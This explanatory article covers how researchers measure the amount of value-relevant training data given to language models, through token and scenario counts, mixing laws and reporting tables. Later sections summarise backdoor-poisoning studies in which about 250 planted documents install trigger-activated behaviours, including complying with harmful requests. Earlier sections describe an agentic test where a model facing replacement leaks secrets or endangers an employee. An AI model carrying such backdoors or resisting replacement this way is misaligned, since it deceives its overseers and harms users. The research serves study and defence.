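# Choosing the unit of dose in data mixture experiments on model values

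## What a dose of training data is

Data mixture experiments on model values test how a language model's training data shapes its conduct. Researchers add material about good or bad conduct, such as stories in which an AI admits a mistake or medical answers that are subtly harmful, then train the model and measure how its behaviour has changed. They usually repeat this with several different amounts. The amount of value-relevant training data that a model receives is its dose, a word borrowed from pharmacology and toxicology. The dose can be measured in tokens, documents, episodes or scenarios, and published experiments differ in which unit they use.

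### How a language model learns from text

A language model processes and predicts text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text, and two tokenizers can split the same page into different numbers of tokens. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next, about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program then calculates how much each of the model's internal numbers, its weights, contributed to the loss, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it.

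One such shift is called a gradient step. The examples used for a single step form a batch, and one full pass over the dataset is an epoch. In a worked example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 give an epoch of 20 steps. Batch sizes vary widely. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter reports that each pretraining step for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, covered 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens, or over four million tokens, while each later fine-tuning step covered 256 prompts. A short chat is therefore a tiny fraction of the pretraining batch but a noticeable part of the fine-tuning batch.

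A trained token is one on which the training program computes the loss. In pretraining, this includes every token. In fine-tuning on conversations, developers normally mask the user's messages, so the model reads them as context but the program computes no loss on them. When a conversation has several assistant replies, some developers train on all of them and others only on the last, as the RLHF Book explains. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats ordinary masking as a weight of 0 on prompt tokens and 1 on response tokens, and proposes weights in between, so a token can also count partially.

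### What each stage of training uses

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage uses data in a different form. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model family from start to finish, including pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and similar text.

Midtraining continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, more specialised selection of documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as an intermediate phase that adds specialised data while keeping some general data in the mix. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) extends the phase to 500 billion tokens, and all four measures of the model's readiness for later training were still improving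 at that length.

Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, mostly conversations in which the assistant replies as the developer wants the model to. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two epochs. They then trained on 270,000 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

In reinforcement learning, the developer provides tasks and a way to score attempts, but doesn't need to provide example answers. The model writes the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the text in a reinforcement learning dose is therefore written by the model, and nobody knows its length in tokens until the run is over.

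The data mixture of a training stage is its set of sources and the share of each, normally measured in tokens. For Llama 3, Meta gave new datasets a weight of 30% and the standard pretraining blend 70%, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025). Replay data is ordinary text that developers mix in so that the model keeps its general abilities, and it can make up much of the mixture. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a midtraining stage meant to teach a model to handle very long texts. About 83% of the tokens in that stage came from the shorter length ranges of earlier stages.

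There is good reason to use replay. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on a mixture with 20% code, the models became better at code, and forgot less of their general pretraining, than models that switched to code alone. In a values experiment, replay also lowers the share of value data without changing its absolute amount.

### What a model's values are, and how researchers score them

In these experiments, a model's values are tendencies that a researcher can measure: which option the model picks, what it advises a user to do, and how it acts when it has tools and a task. Calling them values does not imply that the model has an inner life. Asking a model about its tendencies is not enough to measure them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would cave to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, then compared the answers with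 the models' behaviour in nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well.

Multiple-choice dilemmas are the easiest tests to score. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, and measured how often a model chose the misaligned one. They averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt because wording and answer order can affect the choice. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) draws on DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which each option is linked to values. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Favouring disclosure counts towards values such as honesty and courage, while opposing it counts towards privacy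 and independence. *D2VBench* (2026) argues that an either-or format oversimplifies dilemmas and hides whether any real reasoning led to the choice.

Open answers keep more of that complexity, but they have to be graded, in practice by another model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each model 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases, to test whether it turns down money, access or autonomy that its task does not require. A second model sorted the replies, and only a clear refusal counted as aligned. The grader agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. Most of the noise came from the tested models, which answer differently each time, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better grader would have.

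An agentic test gives the model tools and a task. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which the model runs a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak secrets or put an employee in danger to prevent it. The score is the rate at which the model does such things. Agentic tests can also measure effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts how many times a model tries to send a small sum in bitcoin to different recipients when its tools are unreliable. For three leading models, the counts correlate with how much the model says it likes each recipient, at between 0.42 and 0.62. This correlation is loose enough that two sensible measures of the same value could give somewhat different curves.

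### Four units for one scenario

In an invented example, an assistant drafting a food charity's yearly report notices that the draft counts 4,000 meals twice. The director asks it to leave the figure alone because a grant depends on it. The assistant declines and offers a sentence explaining the correction to donors.

A researcher could put this into training data as an 800-token article about the incident, a two-turn chat with one message from the director and one reply, or a ten-turn chat in which the director keeps pressing and the assistant replies five times. The lengths below are made up, but not unusual.

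| Telling | Tokens | Trained tokens | Documents | Episodes | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 800 | 800 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-turn chat | 200 | 120 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten-turn chat | 1,500 | 900, or 180 if only the last reply counts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All together | 2,500 | 1,820 or 1,100 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A document is one separate training text, so the article is a document and so is each chat. An episode is one complete interaction, which can be a whole conversation with any number of turns or one attempt at a task in reinforcement learning. A scenario is one distinct situation that calls for a value judgement, and each text that presents it is a telling. A scenario with many tellings still counts as one scenario. Software can count tokens, documents and episodes, but counting scenarios takes judgement, since people may disagree on whether the same story told about a school and its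 exam results is a new situation or the old one retold.

### The dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots a measured value or behaviour against the dose. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) formally defines dose and response for image generators, and its definition carries over easily to text. The dose is the share of training images that a labelling program flags as unsafe. The response is the expected share of unsafe pictures among those the trained model produces from a fixed set of prompts. The unsafe share of the output was 16.6% at a dose of zero, 20.6% at 1.2%, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. The curve starts well above zero, climbs quickly and then flattens.

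Other curves have a threshold. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varied the share of harmful answers, and compared each version with one trained only on correct answers. The figures are changes in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
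| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Both columns describe the same trained weights. With reasoning on, the model appears unaffected until harmful answers make up nearly all of the data, but with reasoning off, its behavior starts to worsen when only a small share of the data is harmful. Test conditions can therefore change the shape of a curve even when the dose and its unit stay fixed.

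People who have to write or buy the data want such curves so they can find the smallest amount that works. The amount they find depends partly on the precision of the test. Kaplan's 4.7-point drop at 25% comes from a comparison that reliably detects only shifts of about 8 points or more, and a test with more questions might detect an effect at a lower dose.

When gains level off at high doses, the cause may be the limits of the test rather than the limits of the data. Li and colleagues kept their midtraining data at 41 million tokens and raised the number of fine-tuning samples from 1,250 to 80,000. On one model, two training methods that had produced very different levels of misalignment at small doses both came close to zero at the top of the range, so the test could no longer separate them.

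The most ambitious use of a dose measure is to forecast results for a larger model or a longer run that would be too expensive to repeat. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It reports how well 500 million tokens of safety text, placed at the end of pretraining, protected models against the erosion of safe behaviour in later training. The protection was 9.1 points on a set of benchmarks after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points after 504 billion, with a good deal of variation between runs, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The number of safety tokens was the same each time, but their share of all training fell from about 1% to about 0.01%. A forecast that assumed equal tokens would have equal effects would have been badly wrong.

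"Twice the dose" of training data has no meaning until the unit is named, because two datasets can be equal in one unit and very different in another. Suppose a team has 1,000 two-turn chats of 200 tokens, each about a different scenario, and wants to double the dose. It could add 1,000 chats about new scenarios, add 1,000 new chats about the old scenarios, train on the old chats for a second epoch, or lengthen each chat to 400 tokens. Each option increases the training tokens from 200,000 to 400,000, but only the first increases the number of scenarios.

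Published work has the same ambiguity. The alignment dose in Tice and colleagues' work can be stated as about 1% of the training data, 5.5 billion tokens, some 7.5 million documents, or the 2,671 test questions around which they generated those documents. Friedrich and colleagues reached their two highest doses by duplicating the 96,000 unsafe images from their 1.2% dose. Plotted against the number of distinct unsafe images, their last three points would line up vertically, and the curve would no longer be smooth.

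The choice of unit also affects which data looks efficient. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's rate of misconduct in staged dilemmas to about 1% with roughly 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. They achieved the same rate with 3 million tokens, about 28 times fewer, of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The ratio could be much larger or smaller if the dose were counted in conversations or distinct dilemmas.

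Toxicologists have faced a version of this problem. *Nanotoxicology*, a review of research on very small particles, describes experiments in which researchers put titanium dioxide into the lungs of rats and mice. At equal mass, 20-nanometre particles caused much more inflammation than 250-nanometre particles, so the two sizes had different dose-response curves, as if they were different substances. Surface area was the better unit of dose because both sizes fell on the same curve when the researchers used it.

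## Record the dose in every unit

Four numbers connect the units of dose: the number of scenarios (S), the mean number of tellings per scenario (m), the mean length of a telling in tokens (L) and the number of epochs (e). Their product is the number of tokens the model sees during training (T):

T = S × m × L × e

S × m is the number of documents, and S × m × e is the number of documents the model reads, counting repeats. The identity is exact when L is an average over all the documents and the model sees each document equally often. If it sees some more often than others, e has to be an average weighted by document length.

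A reader can calculate the total from the four factors but can't recover the factors from the total. Suppose the model reads each of two hypothetical corpora once.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios (S) | 200 | 2,500 |
| Tellings per scenario (m) | 50 | 1 |
| Documents (S × m) | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Tokens per telling (L) | 500 | 2,000 |
| Tokens seen (T) | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

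Doses A and B contain the same number of tokens, but A has 4 times as many documents and B has 12.5 times as many scenarios. A researcher who recorded only tokens would plot both at the same point on the horizontal axis of a dose-response curve. If the models trained on them then behaved differently, readers couldn't tell why.

### A test for units

A unit is good if two training sets with equal doses, measured in that unit, give equal responses, whatever else differs between them. In the experiments with titanium dioxide, doses with equal surface area gave equal responses, but doses with equal mass did not.

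To run the test on corpora A and B, a team would train a model on all of A and measure its response. It would then look for the amount of B-style text (new scenarios, with one 2,000-token telling each) that produces the same response. If tokens are the right unit, the team will need 5 million tokens. If documents are the right unit, it will need 10,000 articles, or 20 million tokens. If scenarios are the right unit, it will need 200 articles, or 400,000 tokens. The largest prediction is 50 times the smallest, so the team could tell them apart even with fairly noisy measurements. It does need to use doses at which the response is still changing, because a model that already scores 100% will also score 100% at ten times the dose.

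Experiments on skills rather than values suggest that the obvious units often fail. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on worked reasoning and kept the number of examples seen, S × m × e, constant. Scores on hard maths and science tests rose with fewer distinct examples and more epochs. *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a dataset by its token total, the number of examples times their mean length. Results varied with how the subset was picked, and the paper concludes that the token total alone does not determine how efficiently a model learns.

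*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers runs on four datasets with equal numbers of examples and epochs. The datasets differed by 18 to 23 times in trained tokens per example, so equal numbers of examples were clearly not equal doses. The choice of dataset explained 56–87% of the variation in final loss, while batch size and learning rate explained at most 7% each. The paper attributes the effect of dataset choice to total tokens, but the datasets presumably differed in content too. Models trained on the datasets with more trained tokens also improved less over the baseline, although a larger dose would normally be expected to have a larger effect.

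No unit is likely to pass the test for every difference, since a badly written scenario probably teaches less than a good one however they are counted. A unit only has to pass for the differences that matter to its user, so the best unit can depend on the purpose.

The right unit for a budget depends on what the money is spent on. Computing costs depend on the total number of tokens processed, including replay data and the user's messages. The cost of generating text also includes unused drafts. Baines, Bostock and colleagues kept 94,733 of the 117,501 documents that language models wrote for the main part of their study (*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026). If people write the scenarios, the cost depends on S. At ten minutes per scenario, corpus A would take 33 hours to write and corpus B would take 417.

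A researcher trying to explain a mechanism wants the unit that makes different curves coincide, because that unit is a clue to what the model is learning from. If the response depends on the number of scenarios, and retelling the same scenario adds nothing, the model is probably learning about the situations rather than the wording.

The right unit for comparing formats depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the food charity example, a researcher who wants to know which format has more effect per scenario would compare one 800-token article with one 200-token chat. To find out which has more effect per trained token, they would compare the article with six or seven such chats.

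A forecast needs a unit that still works at untested sizes and lets the team set the dose before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, these requirements rule out tokens, but not episodes.

### The choices inside a token count

Two careful people could count the tokens in the same dataset and get figures several times apart. Tokens are therefore a less objective unit than they may seem, even though software counts them.

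One reason is that a text's token count depends on the tokenizer, and only its size in bytes is fixed, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out. *TokSuite* (2025) gave models with different tokenizers the same token budget and the same documents in the same order. Converting the training batches back into text showed that the models had trained on different amounts of it. This doesn't always matter, since *TokSuite*'s findings about each tokenizer's robustness did not change when it trained four models on equal amounts of text instead.

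The kind of text can affect the number of bytes per token more than the choice of tokenizer does. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports documents ranging from about 2.4 to 5.5 bytes per token, with a much smaller difference between the tokenizers of two model families, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1. At those extremes, 10 megabytes of text is 4.2 million tokens or 1.8 million. Informal stories and technical memos with equal token counts may therefore contain quite different amounts of text.

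Another choice is whether to count all tokens or only trained ones. Suppose corpora A and B each have 5 million tokens. A consists of chats in which the assistant's replies make up 40% of the tokens, and B consists of articles. With ordinary masking, the model trains on only the replies in A but on every token in B, so A has 2 million trained tokens and B has 5 million.

Software defaults can change these figures without anyone noticing. The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used fine-tuning program, describes two ways to store a chat. If the file separates each prompt from its completion, the program computes the loss only on the completion. If the file holds a plain list of messages, the program computes the loss on everything, unless the researcher switches on an option to limit it to assistant messages. The same chats in corpus A could therefore supply 2 million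 or 5 million trained tokens, depending on the file's layout. The token count in the program's log would be the same either way, because it covers all tokens processed. Researchers can count the trained tokens with a custom loss function instead. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the trainer gives this function the number of prediction targets in each batch. Adding these numbers up over the run gives the trained tokens.

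Padding can inflate a token count. Training programs handle a batch as a rectangular grid, so they fill out shorter texts with blank tokens unless they pack several texts into one row. The loss excludes these blanks, but a counter may include them. In the forum thread *Track include_num_input_tokens_seen in Trainer*, a user noticed that one of Hugging Face's counters appeared to include padding and would also be inaccurate for training on completions only.

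Truncation has the opposite effect. Programs cut texts that exceed a maximum length, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that this can discard important tokens at the end. Losing the end is a problem for data about values, because a chat ends with the assistant's reply and a story often ends with the decision. If every article in corpus B is 2,000 tokens long, a limit of 1,280 would cut the corpus from 5 million tokens to 3.2 million. It would still have 2,500 documents, but some might no longer contain the value judgement.

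The dose also depends on the number of epochs. Baines and colleagues report this well for their midtraining data, which describes a fictional shipping world where AI dispatchers follow a charter of rules. One dataset has 47,633 documents and 47.5 million tokens, counted with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 and excluding special tokens. They trained the model on it for four epochs, so they list the dose as 190 million "presented" tokens. Their largest dose, 1 billion presented tokens, has 250 million distinct ones. Because they give both documents and tokens, a reader can also work out that the average document in the smaller dataset is just under 1,000 tokens long.

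OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports its dose in both documents (230,000) and tokens (about 340 million), or roughly 1,500 tokens per document. If OpenAI trained on each document once, its dose exceeded the 190-million-token dose by a factor of 1.8 in tokens presented, 4.8 in documents and 7.2 in distinct tokens. The token ratios are approximate unless both teams used the same tokenizer.

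Replay data could confuse this comparison further. Baines and colleagues mixed their documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, so the midtraining stage came to about 380 million tokens. OpenAI added no other data. Someone comparing the total size of the two stages might think the models had received similar doses. Replay is not part of the dose, but readers need to know the amount to calculate the documents' share of the data or the compute used.

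### One dose with three token counts

The same study contains three different token counts for some of its fine-tuning data. After midtraining, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favour the same crew for a voyage. In one version they replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with ones where the two conflict and the assistant chooses profit, which was enough to reverse the preference that midtraining had instilled. They put the conflicting data at 45,000 tokens in the caption of their opening figure, 80,000 in the introduction and 180,000 in an appendix on model size.

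The description of the examples narrows down what these figures could mean. Each example is 300 to 1,200 tokens long, and about 2% of that is the assistant's reply. One pass over 164 examples should therefore come to between 49,200 and 196,800 tokens, and training made two passes.

| Stated tokens | Where | Tokens per example if the figure covers one pass | Tokens per example if it covers two | Reply tokens, at 2% |
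|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | Caption | 274 | 137 | 900 |
| 80,000 | Introduction | 488 | 244 | 1,600 |
| 180,000 | Appendix | 1,098 | 549 | 3,600 |

None of the three figures can be a count of trained tokens. The program computed the loss only on the replies, which would total a few thousand tokens at most over both passes. All three figures must mostly count text that the model only received as input.

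Epochs could explain part of the gap. If 80,000 is one pass and 180,000 is two, the implied averages are 488 and 549 tokens per example, which are close, though rounding alone would not explain the difference. The caption's 45,000 would still be unexplained, and it is slightly below the minimum for a single pass. It is exactly a quarter of 180,000, which would fit four epochs. Baines and colleagues mention fine-tuning runs of two to four epochs, but their settings for this task specify two.

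Different runs are a less likely explanation. The caption and the introduction appear to describe the same model, GLM-4.5-Air, after the same 190 million tokens of midtraining. The appendix covers three models, but Baines and colleagues used the same fixed set of episodes for all of them. Even a fresh random draw of 164 examples would change the average length little. With lengths between 300 and 1,200 tokens, the standard deviation cannot exceed 450 tokens, so the standard error of the average is at most about 35 tokens.

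The choice of tokenizer may also contribute to the difference in token counts. Baines and colleagues used Gemma's tokenizer for the counts in at least one chart, while GLM-4.5-Air has its own. The examples are full of numbers, which some tokenizers split digit by digit, so the two tokenizers' counts could differ more than they would for ordinary prose, though a fourfold difference would still be very surprising.

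Each of these figures may be correct for a way of counting that the text does not spell out. The number of examples is 164 throughout, and the midtraining data is much larger than the conflicting data in every case, since 190 million tokens is about 4,200, 2,400 or 1,100 times as many. But anyone placing this dose on a curve beside another team's would face a fourfold uncertainty about where to put it. A short note on the tokenizer, the number of passes and the treatment of prompts would have removed that uncertainty.

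### What to report

Regulators have run into the same problem with whole training sets. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes a Model Documentation Form. On the form, as Dastra reproduces it, developers give the number of data points to at least one significant figure and define the unit, for example as tokens or documents. Open Future (2024) had proposed publishing a fuller record, with the number of works, the number of tokens, the size in gigabytes, and details of the tokenization so that readers can compare figures.

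The public summaries that developers now file are much coarser. In the summary for its Apertus 1.5 models, Swiss AI (2026) ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens and added that the total was 17 trillion. The lowest box is for anything under 1 billion, so values datasets of 3 million and 300 million tokens would look the same.

Experiments on values need a more detailed record. The table below lists what every report should state, with entries for corpora A and B. Details missing from the earlier description are invented.

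| What to state | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the data and training stage | Two-turn chats, fine-tuning | Articles, midtraining |
| Distinct scenarios, and the rule for counting them | 200; a new setting alone does not make a new scenario | 2,500; same rule |
| Tellings per scenario, mean and range | 50 for every scenario | 1 for every scenario |
| Documents and episodes | 10,000 documents, all of them episodes | 2,500 documents, no episodes |
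| Tokens per telling, mean and range | 500 (300 to 900) | 2,000 for every article |
| Size in bytes | 21 million | 24 million |
| Tokenizer, and whether special tokens count | Gemma 3, not counted | Gemma 3, not counted |
| Maximum length, and tokens lost to truncation | 2,048, none lost | 2,048, none lost |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens seen, without padding | 5 million | 5 million |
| Trained tokens seen | 2 million | 5 million |
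| Replay data | None | 5 million tokens of web text |
| All tokens in the stage | 5 million | 10 million |
| Batch size and number of steps | 32 chats, 313 steps | 100,000 tokens, 100 steps |

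## Choose between a share of the mixture and an absolute amount

Researchers can state a dose as a share of the data mixture or as an absolute amount, such as a number of tokens or documents. The choice makes no difference while the total stays the same, but it matters when planning a larger run. The alignment documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment made up about 1% of the training data, or 5.5 billion tokens. In a run of 17 trillion tokens, the size Swiss AI gave for Apertus 1.5, 1% would be 170 billion tokens. A team would need all 170 billion if the effect depends on the share, but only the original 5.5 billion, or 0.03% of the mixture, if it depends on the absolute amount.

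Research on mixing data for general ability mostly measures dose as a share of the mixture. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data, has found behaviours that depend on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share. We can't tell from the best-known experiments with good and bad advice whether the number or the share matters for values, because they changed both at once.

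### Data mixing laws

A data mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the shares of its training sources. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), treats each share as the probability that the training program draws its next text from that source. This definition does not include the length of the run. Developers typically train small models on a few dozen mixtures, fit a law to the results, and train the large model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

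Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed an exponential form:

Lossᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ)

Lossᵢ is the loss on unseen text from source i, and r₁ to rₘ are the shares of the m training sources. The constant cᵢ is the loss no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ scales the part that the mixture can change. Each tᵢⱼ measures how training on source j affects the loss on source i, and is negative if the training lowers that loss and positive if it raises it. Researchers estimate c, k and t from their runs.

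Ye and colleagues got the form from a simple experiment. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters (weights) for 30 billion tokens each on mixtures of code and web pages, with code at five shares from 25% to 75%. After they subtracted a constant from the loss, the logarithm of the remainder followed a straight line when plotted against the share. They decided against a power law, the usual shape in this field, because it goes to infinity as the share approaches zero. A model trained on no code still has a moderate loss on code because of what it has learned from other text.

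Suppose a team mixes stories about honest AI assistants with web text and measures the loss on unseen stories. Web text makes up the rest of the mixture, so the law reduces to c + k × exp(t × r), where r is the share of stories. The team trains three models of the same size for equally long and gets a loss of 3.00 with no stories, 2.70 with 10% and 2.49 with 20%. The first ten percentage points reduced the loss by 0.30 and the next ten by 0.21, which is 70% as much. Under the law, each further ten points reduces the loss by 70% as much as the previous ten, so a mixture with 30% stories should reduce it by another 0.147, to 2.34. The fitted constants are c = 2.00, k = 1.00 and t = −3.57.

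This law holds for only one model size and one length of run. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, brought both into an additive form:

Loss = E + 1 / (C₁r₁^γ₁ + … + Cₘrₘ^γₘ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a constant that remains no matter how large the model is or how long it trains. For each source, C measures how much the source helps, and γ controls how the benefit changes as the source's share r grows. N is the number of parameters and D is the total number of training tokens, while A, α, B and β describe how the loss falls as N and D increase. Shukor and colleagues fitted the law to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The mean error ranged from 0.31% on a large collection of web pages to 4.45% on Wikipedia.

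An additive law can pass through the same three points as the exponential one. If the constant parts add up to 2.00 and web text has C = 1 and γ = 1, the additive law fits the points when the stories have C = 9.0 and γ = 1.23.

| Share of stories | Exponential law | Additive law |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (measured) | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 1% (predicted) | 2.965 | 2.979 |
| 10% (measured) | 2.700 | 2.700 |
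| 20% (measured) | 2.490 | 2.490 |
| 30% (predicted) | 2.343 | 2.364 |

The two laws predict nearly the same improvement at a 30% share. At 1%, the exponential law predicts an improvement of 0.035, which is 1.7 times the additive law's 0.021. Value data often makes up about 1% of a mixture or less, and the laws have been tested little at such small shares. Shukor and colleagues fitted theirs to mixtures in which every source had a share of at least 10%, and Ye and colleagues changed shares in steps of 12.5 percentage points.

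### Where the absolute amount comes in

Neither law has a separate term for the absolute amount of text from one source. In the additive law, a longer run reduces the loss through D but leaves the effect of each share unchanged, so the best mixture is the same for every model size and length of run. *BiMix* (2024) also treats the share and the number of training steps as separable influences on the loss.

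This is convenient but probably too simple. Shukor and colleagues also fitted a joint law, in which A and B depend on the mixture, and under that law the best mixture changes with scale. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) cautions that a ratio chosen in one setting may no longer be the best when model size, training budget or data reuse changes. Chen and colleagues list poor transfer between data sources, models and validation sets among the field's main unsolved problems.

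Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive a law that includes both the share and the amount. In their theory, a model has room for a limited number of skills. All sources teach the same basic skills, but each also has specialised skills of its own, and these compete for the remaining room. For any one source, the law is approximately:

Loss = c × x^(−b) + A × (D × r)^(−a) + E

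Here x is the room the model has for the source's skills, which depends on the model's size and on the shares of all the sources. D × r, the total number of tokens multiplied by the source's share, is the number of tokens from that source. The constants a, b, c, A and E are specific to the source. A larger share gives the source's skills more room, and more tokens from the source give the model more practice at each skill it has room for. For example, 100 million tokens of stories are 1% of a 10-billion-token run and 0.1% of a 100-billion-token run. The practice term would be the same in both runs, but the stories would get less room in the larger one.

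Dai and Zheng tested the formula on 64 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. Its mean relative error on unseen mixtures was 1.53%, against 2.21% for the additive law and 6.99% for the exponential one. Without the practice term, the error was 2.06%. But all 64 models trained on 25 billion tokens, so D × r was always the share multiplied by a constant, and the better fit can't show that the amount matters independently of the share. The theory's success at choosing mixtures for larger models and longer runs is more relevant evidence, although model size and run length increased together in those tests.

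### Loss on text is not a measure of values

All of these laws predict loss on text, and a model's conduct can change a lot while its loss barely changes. Suppose a single token in the 800-token article about the food charity's report determines whether the assistant corrects the figure or leaves it alone, and training raises that token's probability from 1% to 50%. The loss on the token falls from 4.6 to 0.7, but the average loss over the article falls by only 0.005. A model could reduce its average loss far more by learning the style of charity news.

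A mixing law for values would need a second step that predicts behaviour from loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) takes a similar step for skills, combining a mixing law with one that estimates benchmark accuracy from loss.

For values, the best evidence of such a link comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in other situations. In most of the runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment increased roughly logarithmically as the loss on the bad training data fell. The link seems weak for individual examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated how much each piece of bad advice contributed to misalignment and found that neither its loss nor its length was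 a good predictor. If longer examples have no more influence than shorter ones, the number of examples may be a better unit than tokens for this kind of data.

### When the number of documents matters more than the share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in pretraining data that taught models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

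Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the effect had depended on the share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest.

Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so their size might have made up for the dilution. Two other experiments make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the usual amount of data, with similar results. They then continued training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the share of planted documents between 0.1% and 5%. How reliably the model switched depended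 mainly on how many planted documents it had been trained on by that point.

The result also held in fine-tuning, where the planted examples taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For every planted example, the researchers included one in which the model refuses a harmful request that has no trigger, so the ratio of compliance to refusal stayed at one to one and only the amount of unrelated data changed. The experiment shows that unrelated data barely dilutes a triggered behaviour, but not what would happen with many more refusals per planted example.

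Souly and colleagues found that planted documents were less effective when many were packed into the same batch, so the model had to read more of them. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of consecutive gradient steps on such data. 250 documents give five steps when packed 50 to a batch, but up to 250 when scattered. If they are right, the number of steps that include relevant data would predict the effect better than the number of documents. They saw this drop in effectiveness only at high densities, which they don't expect in realistic attacks on pretraining. In fine-tuning on value data, though, every example in a batch may be relevant.

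### From triggered behaviour to broad values

These results may not carry over to broad values such as honesty under pressure. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so only the planted documents teach the model how to respond to it. That is presumably why adding more ordinary text dilutes them so little. But pretraining data is full of people who tell the truth, lie or keep quiet when a grant or a job depends on it. New documents about honesty therefore have to shift a tendency the model already has, and the strength of that tendency probably depends on how much other text the model has read. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

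Some evidence suggests that broad behaviour does depend on the rest of the data. As described earlier, a fixed amount of safety text gave less protection the longer the model had already trained. But the safety text's smaller share of the data may not be the cause, since a model that has trained for longer might be harder to change for other reasons.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage to a model rather than a hidden behaviour. They corrupted a known share of the pretraining tokens and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × s^a, where s is the corrupted share and C and a are fitted constants. They prove that the exponent a would generally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with the share, so halving the share would cut the damage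 to a quarter. In their runs, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. A curve measured on a small model may therefore have the wrong shape for a large one. Each corrupted model had the same token budget as its clean counterpart, so the number of corrupted tokens rose in proportion to their share.
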